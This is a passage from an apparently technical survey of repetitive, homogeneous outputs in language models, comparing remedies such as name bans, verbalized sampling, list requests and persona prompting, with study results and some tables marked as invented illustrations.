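
| Method | Match on a known name | Match on a new name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
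| No remedy | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Reviewer with a running count | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

On average, banning a list of names produced much more variety, along with a few new favourites such as "Hemlock", which Gemma used 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call the rise in new names a balloon effect and conclude that lists displace repetition without removing it. However, the ban removed 6.8 percentage points of matches on known names and added only about 1.1 on new ones, so roughly a sixth of the repetition came back. The resulting match rate of 1.6% is what about 60 equally common names would give, compared with 14 before the ban.

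Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. Llama 3.3 70B gave characters proper names in only 12% of its stories when the prompt had no list of names to avoid. Adding the list led it to name characters more often, but it kept reusing "Zorvath" (78 times) and "Zephyrine" (73 times), and its match rate rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

The new names were also less natural. The share of characters whose first name appears in an official register of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Someone who wants stories about ordinary people may prefer repeated real names, such as Elias, to varied but invented ones, such as Zorvath.

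The study didn't test a ban on a single name, but the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. The most common name had an average share of about 22%. If a model with that share and a 7.3% match rate were banned from using its most common name, and the other names kept their relative probabilities, the match rate would fall to about 4.0%, but the second most common name would become the most common, with a larger share than before.

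A fixed list can't adjust to this, but a growing one can. In the last row of the table, a second model checked each story against a running count and asked for a rewrite if any name had already appeared more than three times or in more than 1% of stories. This reduced matches on new names too, but token use varied unpredictably, from 470 to 16,885 per story. Each language also needs its own list, because the 50 most common names in one language overlapped by an average of only 9% with those in another.

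### Showing the model its earlier answers

Instead of compiling a list, a user can ask for another answer in the same conversation. The earlier answers are then part of the prompt. They could reduce repetition by showing the model what to avoid, or increase it, because models tend to continue patterns in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues, who traced mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, compared this approach with other kinds of request. For each task, they used nine or ten models and collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts. The scores are average embedding distances multiplied by 100, so a higher score means more varied responses.

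| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per fresh session | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Another" in the same conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Five answers in a list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Keeping the conversation going nearly doubled the variety of jokes but did much less for poems and stories. A joke often depends on a single pun, which is easy to avoid once it has appeared, whereas a poem can change its subject and still keep the imagery and rhythm of the last one. Quality, as scored by a model, stayed the same or rose slightly in all three tasks.

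The benefit also depends heavily on the model. Another test used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers per question with each method. With separate requests, Claude 4 Sonnet gave 5% of the possible answers. Continuing the conversation raised this to 20%, and asking for lists of 20 raised it to 60%. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 11%, 68% and 70%, so continuing the conversation worked almost as well as asking for lists.

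How the prompt presents the earlier answers probably matters. When Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 successful ideas from previous research, the average similarity of its new ideas rose from 0.377 to 0.403. The model may have treated the earlier ideas as examples to follow. When they told it how similar the existing ideas were, the average was 0.432, the highest of any strategy they tried.

Long conversations also give the model more text to process. If a program resends every earlier story with each request, a model writing 30 stories of 500 words has to reread about 217,000 words in total. Sending a ten-word summary of each story instead cuts this to around 4,400 words, though none of the studies here compared the two methods.

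New ideas also run out over a long session. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues collected about 1,200 product ideas per session in batches of 30, with all the earlier ideas in the prompt. About 13.8% of the ideas were near-copies of earlier ones (similarity of at least 0.8) with the basic prompt, and 11.7% with the three-step prompt. Its advantage was largest between 100 and 500 ideas and disappeared by about 750. In earlier tests, the ideas became less relevant unless each new request repeated that the products were for college students.

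### Asking for several answers at once

A list lets the model take its earlier answers into account without a long conversation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, measured the effect with 18 open models and prompts taken from real conversations. They collected 50 answers to each prompt by asking for one answer at a time, for two different answers, or for all the answers the model could think of. A classifier counted the distinct answers, and a reward model rated their quality from 1 to 10. These are the results with a model chosen at random for each prompt:

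| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 |
| All possible answers | 27.8 | 3.7 |

Asking the model to list everything doubled the number of distinct answers but reduced their quality, likely in part because the answers were shorter. On a second set of prompts, answers averaged only about a third as long when the model listed everything as when it gave one answer. The shorter length hardly matters for book titles or product names, but a list of ten stories may be ten short sketches.

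The tradeoff was still worthwhile by the researchers' own measure, which rose from 9.9% to 18.1%. This measure adds up the quality of the distinct answers and divides by the maximum possible. But someone who wants one good answer has no reason to ask for a list.

Answers also repeat across separate lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about seven answers per list, so it took around seven lists to reach 50 answers, and only 24 of those were distinct. For GPT-5.4, 27 were distinct. A user who asks for five exercises in one session and five more in a new session may get several of the same ones.

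Meincke and colleagues compared about 1,200 ideas from their various prompts and found a collapsible laundry hamper 30 times, a portable smoothie maker 30 times and a bedside caddy 25 times. These common ideas often came early in a response, so taking the first idea from each of ten lists might produce several laundry hampers, while later ideas are more likely to differ. Meincke and colleagues therefore suggest asking for longer lists. This advice suits short ideas better than long texts, since quality tends to fall as the number of answers per request rises.

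### How verbalized sampling works

Verbalized sampling adds a probability to each answer in a list. A prompt might read:

> Write five responses to the request "Tell me a joke about coffee." Next to each, put a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that response is, compared with everything else you could have written. Choose the five at random from the whole range of possibilities.

*Gacha Decoding* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, puts similar instructions in the system prompt and has the model return the texts and probabilities in a format that software can read. The procedure is as follows:

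1. The user decides how many responses to collect in total and how many to ask for at a time. Thirty jokes in groups of five take six requests.
2. The model returns five jokes, each with a number. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the numbers are 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07.
3. A user who wants many jokes keeps all five. If an application needs only one, software can draw it using the numbers as weights. They add up to 0.62, so the first joke would have a 0.18/0.62 = 29% chance.
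4. The user repeats the request in a fresh session until there are enough responses.

In one variant, the model reasons before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for five more in the same conversation. The user can also set a limit, such as "only responses with a probability below 0.1".

Zhang and colleagues explain the method by imagining a fully collapsed model that always returns its single most probable response. It tells the same joke whenever it is asked for one. If it is asked for a list of jokes, it always gives the same list, but drawing from that list at random gives every joke on it an equal chance. If the model also writes a probability for each joke, drawing according to those probabilities could reproduce the unequal chances that the base model gave to different jokes. Their proof shows that this is possible if the list includes enough jokes and the probabilities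 are accurate. The proof can't show that real models meet either condition, and a list of five leaves out any other jokes the base model could tell.

### How much it helps

Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling increased diversity in creative writing, measured by embedding distance, by a factor of 1.6 for stories, 1.9 for poems and 2.1 for jokes compared with asking for one answer at a time. But asking for a plain list of answers provided 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Compared with a plain list, verbalized sampling increased the distance by only 6% to 20%.

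For poems, a factor of 1.9 means that the average similarity fell only from 0.89 to 0.78. Asking the model to reason before listing the poems and their probabilities lowered it further, to 0.74.

Human ratings are more favourable to the method. Paid participants rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Each task used a different model.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
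|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list gave most of the benefit for jokes but hardly any for stories, where the benefit seems to have come mainly from the probabilities. These averages are based on only 30 pairs per method for each task, and most pairs had a single rater.

Quality changed little on average. On a 100-point scale, the average score went from 61.9 to 61.0 for poems, 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and 84.0 to 82.8 for jokes. Scores for individual models changed much more. GPT-4.1's poem score dropped from 68.6 to 63.7, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 60.6 to 69.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge and may have favoured its own poems. Having the model reason first gave better poems than asking directly, with an average score of 64.7, but slightly worse stories and jokes. Accuracy on factual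 questions and refusal of harmful requests stayed about the same.

In a comparison of four OpenAI and Google models, verbalized sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in the larger models as in the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of Tülu 3 70B from successive training stages. The diversity of its direct answers fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference training, while verbalized sampling kept diversity at about 15, roughly a third below the base model. This supports their view that the trained model keeps much of the base model's variety.

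Their test with US states shows how the method can fall short. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a state 100 times, it answered "California" 95 times and named only two states in total. With verbalized sampling, it named California 5 times and covered 20 states, leaving out the other 30. The 100 answers came from five requests for 20 answers each. If no list contained the same state twice, all five lists must have contained the same 20 states.

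### Later tests

Liu and colleagues also tried verbalized sampling on their prompts and found that it did no better than asking for a plain list. This fits the creative-writing results reasonably well, where most of the gain came from asking for several answers.

The character-name study had a more favourable result, but it combined verbalized sampling with another change. Each model wrote a story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and software drew one set using those probabilities. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.8%. Verbalized sampling doesn't account for the whole drop, because filling in placeholders without it also reduced repetition significantly. But with placeholders alone, "Elara" was still the most common name in 8 of 19 models.

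The method doesn't track earlier requests, so names keep repeating in long runs. "Elara" was the most common name throughout a run of 209 stories from Qwen 3.5 9B, given to 9% to 12% of the characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues then had the software count the names it had already used and choose the most probable set of names in which each was below 2% in both the model's original stories and the current run. This lowered the match rate to 0.4%, with a fixed token use of about 3.3 times that of writing the story normally.

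Varying the names does little to make the stories themselves more diverse. With a milder penalty on names already used, the average similarity between stories fell by only 0.013.

*Lost in the Request* (2026) used a similar combination to write test messages for email software. Requests for a single rewrite kept producing the same stock opening, so the researchers asked for six at a time, each with a different framing. Software then kept the rewrite whose opening words had appeared least often so far. The researchers call this verbalized sampling, although they selected rewrites by these counts rather than by probability. Much of the benefit may come from the different framings and the selection of rare openings.

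### Whether the stated probabilities mean anything

The model writes these probabilities as text, one token at a time, just as it writes the jokes, and the software doesn't copy them from the softmax. For anything longer than a few words, they can't be the true probabilities of the exact wording. A 100-token story would have a probability of about 0.00003 even if each token had a probability of 0.9, but one example in the paper gives a story about a bear a probability of 0.12. At best, such a number is the probability of getting that kind of story.

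The stated probabilities also don't reliably match how often the model would give an answer if asked for just one. In the opening illustration of Zhang and colleagues' paper, separate requests for a coffee joke return the same joke five times, about a coffee that gets mugged, yet that joke isn't among the five that verbalized sampling returns. Another example gives California a probability of 0.25 and Alaska 0.17, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95% of the time under direct prompting.

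The probabilities a model states contain some information. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet list all the US states with probabilities, and compared these with how often each state appears as an answer in a collection of about 900 million web documents. They measured the difference using KL divergence, where a lower figure means a closer match.

| Model | Direct answers | Plain list, all states equal | Stated probabilities |
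|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.542 | 0.438 | 0.139 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.759 | 0.438 | 0.150 |

The stated probabilities were by far the closest. This shows that the models can estimate which states people write about most, but they may be relying on general knowledge about which states are large and famous rather than looking up the probabilities they learned in training. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy task, and nobody could make the same comparison for every possible story about a bear.

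The exact numbers don't seem to matter much for variety. Asking for a percentage, a confidence score or another related quantity instead of a probability also made poems more varied, and no version was clearly best overall.

In the second test, models simulated people deciding how much to give to charity and wrote several possible replies at each turn. Picking a reply at random matched the real spread of donations better than weighting the choice by the models' stated probabilities. The selection method may not explain the whole difference, because the models also decided how many replies to write in the random version, while the weighted version always had five.

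Setting an upper limit on the probability can still be useful. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, poems, stories and jokes generally became more varied as the limit fell from 1 to 0.001. This could work even if the model's probability estimates are badly wrong, since asking for a response with a probability below 0.001 also means asking for something unusual.

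## Personas as a source of variety

A persona prompt tells the model who it is or who its audience is, as in "You are a baker" or "Write this for a retired sea captain". Users can put the same persona in every request or a different one in each, and these two approaches affect variety very differently.

Haase and colleagues used the same persona, the "most creative person on the planet", in every request, and Schaeffer and colleagues' audit did the same with a poet. Like a request for an unusual answer, a repeated persona can replace one narrow response distribution with another. If each request has a different persona, the responses come from many distributions, so the full set of responses can be varied even if each distribution is narrow.

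### One persona and many

The figures in this table are invented. In the third row, each of five personas uses its own metaphor for time in 85% of responses and the river in the other 15%. In the last row, the personas have less influence, so each uses its own metaphor in 30% of responses and the river in 70%.

| Personas | Ideas in the whole collection | Chance of a match | Effective number of ideas |
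|---|---|---|---|
| None | River 85%, thief 15% | 0.745 | 1.5 |
| A baker every time | Bread 85%, river 15% | 0.745 | 1.5 |
| Five with strong favourites | Five ideas at 17%, river 15% | 0.167 | 6.0 |
| Five with weak favourites | River 70%, five ideas at 6% | 0.508 | 3.0 |

The figures in the last two rows are for software that picks a persona at random for each request, so one in five pairs of responses shares a persona. Using the personas in turn works better for small collections. Two responses from different personas with strong favourites match only when both use the river, and the probability of that is 0.15², or about 0.02.

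In general, if $\bar N$ is the typical effective number of ideas for a single persona (the geometric mean over the personas), the mixture has

$$N_{\text{mix}} = \bar N \, e^{I}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between persona and idea, a measure of how well someone could guess the persona from the idea. It is zero when all the personas give the same ideas in the same proportions. With $K$ equally common personas it can't exceed $\ln K$, so five personas can multiply the effective number by at most five, and they do so only if no two of them share an idea. The factor is 3.9 for the strong favourites in the table and 1.6 for the weak ones.

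Output from a mixture of personas is therefore at least as varied as output from its typical persona. It could still be less varied than output from the same prompt without a persona, if each persona is narrow enough.

### Persona Hub

Developers often train models on text that other models have written, and they need millions of examples that differ from one another. Sending one prompt millions of times won't supply them. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, proposed putting a different persona in each prompt, and built a collection called Persona Hub for the purpose. The method has four steps:

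1. A model reads a piece of web text and describes someone who would be likely to write, read, like or dislike it. A guideline on giving injections to children leads to a pediatric nurse.
2. The model names people with a close relationship to that persona, such as a child whom the nurse treats. Six rounds of this add people who seldom appear on the web.
3. Software removes near-duplicates, using a threshold of 0.9 for both overlap in wording and embedding similarity.
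4. Each remaining persona goes into a short request, for example for a maths problem.

The researchers produced just over a billion personas and initially released 200,000. Given the persona of a removal driver, the model wrote a problem about whether a truck would need to refuel. Given a chemist, it wrote one about the speed of a reaction, and given a musician, one about the period of a sound wave.

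Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1.09 million such problems and trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on nearly all of them. The trained model solved 64.9% of MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 49.6% for the version that Alibaba had trained as an assistant. Two experts checked 200 of the harder problems and found only seven invalid. The problems were clearly useful as training data, but these results don't establish that the personas caused the improvement, because GPT-4o wrote the solutions and the researchers trained no second model on the same number of problems written without personas.

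Ge and colleagues tested variety more directly with pairs of personas whose embedding similarities were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The model wrote one problem for each persona, using greedy decoding. More similar personas led to more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. Even for personas with a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. The researchers conclude that personas can keep data diverse at a scale of a billion examples, but this extrapolates far beyond the few hundred pairs they tested. Embedding similarity also depends partly on a problem's setting, so a question about a driver's fuel and one about a baker's flour may score as less similar even if both need exactly the same division.

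When the prompt also required every problem to involve finance and probability, the problems became more alike, as expected when prompts share more content.

### Coarse personas, detailed personas and length

Persona Hub's descriptions are fairly specific. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether the detail helps. They took 100 creative-writing prompts from Dolly, a human-written collection, and 100 personas from Persona Hub. They also shortened each persona to its first clause, so that a description beginning "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" became "a PR manager".

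Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 answered each prompt with no persona, with the coarse personas and with the detailed ones. In some conditions the prompt also set a word limit based on the length of the human answer. One measure was the compression ratio, which is the size of the text divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. Another measure used embeddings to assess similarity in meaning.

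| Responses | Llama, compression | Llama, likeness in meaning | DeepSeek, compression | DeepSeek, likeness in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 0.57 | 2.36 | 0.58 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 0.58 | 2.30 | 0.58 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 0.58 | 2.27 | 0.58 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 0.55 | 2.29 | 0.54 |
| Detailed persona, word limit | 2.51 | 0.55 | 2.20 | 0.55 |

For comparison, the human answers scored 2.51 for compression and 0.53 for likeness.

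Personas made the wording a little more varied, and a coarse persona did nearly as well as a detailed one. Asking for a shorter answer increased variety more than any persona did in Llama, and about as much in DeepSeek. Part of the effect of shorter answers may be an artefact, because these measures depend on text length. Personas increased variety only in the larger models, and the gain wasn't uniform even there, since Llama repeated more long phrases across responses with a persona than without one.

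The scores for similarity in meaning hardly changed, which suggests that personas change a model's vocabulary more than its ideas. Kambhatla and colleagues are careful to refer only to lexical diversity in their title, *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about re-prompting than it may seem. Each score covers 100 responses to 100 different prompts, with the personas shuffled among them, so the responses would differ in subject regardless of persona. Responses to one prompt sent 100 times are far more repetitive to begin with, and changing the persona could make a bigger difference.

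When the researchers compared answers written with coarse and detailed personas, the answers tended to be more similar for longer prompts (a rank correlation of 0.36). They conclude that a detailed prompt overrides the persona. "Override" is too strong for a correlation of that size, but the direction is consistent with the result for the maths problems about finance. Adding "You are a baker" will probably have less effect if a teacher adds it to 300 words of instructions than to a five-word request.

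They also compared instructions that models wrote using personas from Persona Hub with instructions that people wrote. The two persona-based collections had compression ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, while the two human ones had 2.58 and 2.47. The persona-based collections were less varied on all five measures. Personas evidently don't bring a model up to human variety, but the comparison didn't include instructions that models wrote without personas, so we can't tell from these figures how much personas help.

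### Choosing personas that lie far apart

If similar personas lead to similar responses, the obvious improvement is to choose personas that differ as much as possible. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, started with 997 descriptions of several paragraphs each, which came from Persona Hub by way of another dataset. They tried four ways to arrive at a set of just five:

- *Coverage* picks the five personas that best represent the collection, so that about 90% of the others lie close to at least one of them.
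- *Dispersion* picks the five whose closest pair is as far apart as possible, which favours unusual people.
- *Uniform-coverage sampling* has a model write new personas. It divides the space of embeddings into 1,024 cells and aims to draw equally from every cell the model can reach. This enlarged the collection to 8,553 before the final selection.
- *Evolution* takes isolated personas, has a model criticise them and rewrite them to be more distinctive, and keeps those that land in emptier regions. Dispersion then picks five from the resulting 1,869.

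One evolved persona is a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who plans his flower beds on topographic charts and finds secret solace in soap operas.

None of these methods depends on the task, so the same five personas can be used for any request. In the main test, Gemma 4 31B suggested unusual uses for seven everyday objects. For each object, it wrote five separate responses with five uses each, either with a different persona for each response or with no persona. The fair comparison for a carefully chosen set is five personas picked at random, since any persona adds new material to the prompt.

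| Prompt | Volume of spread | Average embedding distance | Categories per use | Usefulness (1–5) | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare task | 1.42 | 0.188 | 0.288 | 4.30 | 98.4% |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.202 | 0.331 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| Dispersion | 1.96 | 0.202 | 0.357 | 4.23 | 98.6% |
| Evolution | 2.53 | 0.214 | 0.431 | 4.08 | 98.5% |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 0.216 | 0.561 | 3.59 | 93.0% |
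| Creative prompt, no persona | 5.15 | 0.179 | 0.503 | 3.38 | 96.8% |
| Creative prompt with evolution | 6.11 | 0.197 | 0.580 | 3.38 | 97.9% |

In the paper, evolution increased response diversity by 78.8% over the bare task, and 98.5% of the uses were still valid. Random personas increased diversity by only 8.7%.

The 78.8% refers to the volume that the responses' embeddings span after software has reduced them to five dimensions. A volume in five dimensions grows very quickly. Stretching a shape by just 12% in every direction increases its volume by 79%, because 1.12 to the fifth power is about 1.8. The average embedding distance between two uses rose by 14%, and random personas account for more than half of that rise. (In the rescaled distance that underlies the volume, the average rose by 29%, of which random personas account for much less.)

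The category count is easier to interpret, because people sorted the uses by what someone would do with the object. For 25 uses, the scores correspond to about seven categories with the bare task, eight with random personas and eleven with evolution. This is the best evidence here that personas can change ideas as well as vocabulary. It also suggests the choice of personas matters, since evolution added about three times as many categories as random personas did.

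The other two methods produced less variety. Coverage gave an average distance of 0.193, below that of random personas. A representative set contains mostly ordinary people, and Moon and colleagues rightly note that representing a population and producing a wide range of ideas are different goals. Uniform-coverage sampling gave an average distance of 0.207 and 0.378 categories per use.

### What else could explain the gain

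Moon and colleagues attribute the improvement to how far apart the personas are. Across 14 versions of their methods, sets with more widely separated personas tended to give more varied uses, but the correlation was uncertain (0.40, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.78). The matched comparisons are stronger evidence, because switching from coverage to dispersion increased the average distance between responses in all twelve.

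The personas written for the task fit this explanation badly. A model invented five for each task, and the closest two were nearer to each other by cosine distance (0.13) than the closest two random personas (0.25). The task-specific personas still gave more categories of use than evolution did, though their uses were less practical and 7% were invalid. Relevance to the request may matter more than distance in general, much as adding "in the desert" changes a lighthouse story more than a new name does.

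A plain creative prompt with no persona also produced more categories than evolution, but it reduced usefulness more. Adding the evolved personas to that prompt raised the score from 0.503 to 0.580 without reducing usefulness further, so the two methods can work together.

To test whether any extra text would increase variety, the researchers gave the model personas in which nonsense words replaced the real ones. After they deleted nonsense words from the responses, the uses had a higher average distance (0.233) than with any real personas in the table, and 0.384 categories per use. But only 69% of the uses were valid, or about 17 instead of 25, which gives between six and seven categories, no more than with the bare task.

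People still did better on the three objects with human answers. Their answers had 0.739 categories per use, compared with 0.411 for evolution and 0.562 for evolution with the creative prompt. But the human answers were the least varied by average embedding distance, at 0.149. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to the variety of ideas, and it seems more likely to be embedding distance.

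### Longer responses and other models

Moon and colleagues also used five of the open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind study, with 50 responses to each. The average similarity fell from 0.946 with no persona to 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with evolution. Quality fell too, from 4.84 out of 5 to 4.43 and 3.48 respectively. Random personas therefore achieved more than half of evolution's reduction in similarity, with less than a third of its loss in quality.

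The size of that drop in quality is uncertain because the rating model's scores correlated only weakly with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.62 between two halves of the human panel). Still, a drop of more than a point is hard to dismiss. The share of valid responses, 99.2%, shows only that they answered the request.

The last test asked for ten nouns as unrelated as possible. The standard score, which measures variety within each list, barely changed, at 89.1 with no persona, 89.2 with random personas and 89.5 with evolved personas. Personas did reduce repetition across lists. The ten most common words made up 53% of all words with no persona, 44% with random personas and 45% with evolved personas, so evolving the personas did no better than choosing them at random.

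Much simpler personas can also work, and on commercial models. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, made 32 profiles by setting each of five personality traits, such as extraversion, to high or low. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, slogans for a smartphone and uses for everyday objects. If $\kappa$ is the average similarity between two responses, their main measure is

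$$\rho = \frac{1-\kappa_{\text{model}}}{1-\kappa_{\text{human}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's responses are as varied as those of people doing the same task. Without personas, all nine combinations of model and task fell below 1. The mixture of profiles raised the value for every combination except GPT-5.4's uses for objects. GPT-5.4's slogans went from 0.18 to about 0.93, and Claude's from 0.67 to 0.96, which is statistically indistinguishable from human variety.

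These results support varying the persona, and like the coarse descriptions in the Dolly experiment, they suggest that personas needn't be elaborate. But $\rho$ ignores quality, and because Azad and Baten based it on embeddings in this comparison, it might reflect a difference in tone between a shy speaker's slogan and an outgoing speaker's even when both make the same point.

### Sameness in the personas themselves

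Models write most personas, so a collection may repeat the model's habits even before the personas are used in prompts. For example, Moon and colleagues illustrate uniform-coverage sampling with Elias Thorne, a melancholy archival researcher in a book-filled Edinburgh apartment.

Persona collections have become much larger since Persona Hub's first release. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes one with 1,031,732 imagined buyers and about five search queries for each. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes another with 8.3 billion records, roughly one for every person alive. But size is a poor guide to variety. Moon and colleagues' 997 personas amount to about ten distinct ones by a version of the effective number that treats similar embeddings as partly the same. That figure probably overstates their similarity, because descriptions in the same format will have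 similar embeddings whoever they describe. It still suggests that personas added to a large collection contribute much less variety than the first few.

*DeepPersona* (2025) likewise describes existing synthetic personas as often shallow and simplistic. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) treats reliably generating personas for a chosen population as an unsolved problem.

One remedy is to base personas on real people. Persona Hub already does this indirectly by working from web text. *Synthia* (2025) builds personas from social media posts, partly to reduce demographic bias and inconsistent life stories. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) contains 6 million personas whose traits follow the distributions in the US Census. These methods should make a collection of personas more realistic, but a persona doesn't need to be realistic if it only has to suggest a new subject.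 The methods also may not make responses more varied. The poor results for coverage suggest that a representative sample of people may be a weak choice for that purpose.

Stereotypes are harder to avoid because the method relies on them. The chemist's maths problem differs from the musician's because the model gives each of them the most predictable subject. More predictable personas make responses differ more between personas but less within each one. Stereotyping is harmless when a teacher wants exercises with different settings, but it is a serious fault when researchers use personas to stand in for real groups of people. Kambhatla and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which persona prompts flattened or caricatured identities. A persona defined by a job or hobby probably carries less of this risk than one defined by a nationality or religion.

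*Persona Generators* (2026) warns that pushing personas towards the extremes to cover the full range of opinion can also bring out biased, hostile or antisocial personas that post-training normally suppresses. Developers may want these when they test a product against difficult users, but few teachers would want them in a reading exercise. The paper suggests filtering the personas' short outlines before a model expands them into full descriptions.

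## How much variety a task needs, and whether prompting can supply it

Whether a model repeats itself too much depends on the request. Every response to "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should name the same country, however the user words the question. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty correct answers. Always giving Spain as the answer is correct, but it is little help to a teacher who needs several countries for a quiz.

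Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) ask both questions in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*. They sort requests into eight kinds according to what should differ between responses.

| Kind of task | Example | What should differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Many correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
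| Random choice | Roll a make-believe die | The outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | The method |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Facts about history or society | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The aspect covered |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Plot, tone, setting and so on |
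| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The point of view |

Correct solutions to the divisor problem can differ in method but not in their final answer, which is nine. One solution factorises 196 as 2² × 7² and multiplies (2+1) by (2+1). Another lists the pairs 1 × 196, 2 × 98, 4 × 49, 7 × 28 and 14 × 14.

Jain and colleagues tested whether these distinctions match what people notice by having 22 people judge whether 105 pairs of responses were meaningfully different. Half the people used their own judgment, and half used the definition for each pair's type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Language models using the same definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the group that used its own judgment, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. Most of this advantage comes from the easier categories. On creative writing, the three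 models had correlations of 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, and embedding distance had 0.79, so the definitions add little where repetition bothers users most.

Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by purpose instead. Variation is generally bad when the purpose is accuracy or safety, and good when it is usefulness or fair representation of people. One request can have several purposes. Responses to "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" should all agree about dangerous doses and drug interactions, but offer a range of treatments. A single label for the whole request, as in the table, would not show this difference.

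The two frameworks disagree about whether a model's reasoning should vary. Dhingra writes that a reliable model avoids divergence in its reasoning as well as in its answers, while Jain and colleagues treat a second method as useful. Dhingra worries that some of the extra lines of reasoning will be wrong, which is a fair objection to invalid methods but doesn't rule out having two valid ones.

### Prompts that fit the task

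Jain and colleagues turned their table into a prompting method. A model first classifies the task, then receives an instruction written for that kind of task. For a maths problem, the model is told that there is one correct answer and that its solutions should use different strategies. For a story, it is told to vary the tone, genre, point of view, theme or structure.

They compared this with general requests, such as one for responses that represent "diverse values", using five models and 344 prompts, with five responses per prompt. On questions with one correct answer, the general requests and higher temperatures produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which must be wrong. The tailored instructions produced one answer for all three commercial models, though that answer could still be wrong. On maths problems, the tailored instructions produced two or three different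 methods, compared with one for the general requests. The tailored instructions also gave more variety in all five models for stories, advice and other open-ended tasks.

That last result is weaker than it looks, because the judges counted differences using the same definitions as the prompts. If a prompt asks for a change of tone and the judge counts a change of tone, the score rises even when the plot stays the same. Both prompting methods also let the model see its earlier answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how much answers from separate sessions would differ.

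Jain and colleagues argue that the usual trade-off between variety and quality may come from poor measurement. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a reward model, GPT-4o's responses showed a large trade-off. It nearly vanished when the researchers used their own judges to measure variety and scored quality with a checklist written for each prompt. The checklist scores run only from 1 to 5, though, and such a coarse scale could hide a real loss of quality. The trade-off was more noticeable in the two open models, which identified the kind of task correctly only about half the time, compared with 85% for the commercial ones.

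### Matching a target

A simulated survey needs a particular amount of variety. Researchers sometimes ask a model to answer as a member of some group, hoping its answers will be spread like the group's. If 60% of the group agree with a statement, a model that always agrees varies too little, and one that picks an option at random varies too much.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* calls a model's diversity calibrated when two of its responses match as often as two responses from the target population. If $p$ is the target distribution and $q$ the model's, the collision ratio is

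$$R = \frac{\sum_i q_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means that it varies too much, which the paper calls over-dispersion. These figures are invented:

| | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Chance of a match | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.46 | – |
| Repetitive model | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.82 | 1.78 |
| Model that picks at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
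| Model with the shares reversed | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.46 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the ratio is perfect but the simulated opinion is the opposite of the public's. Calibrated diversity is necessary for a good simulation, but this result shows that it is far from sufficient.

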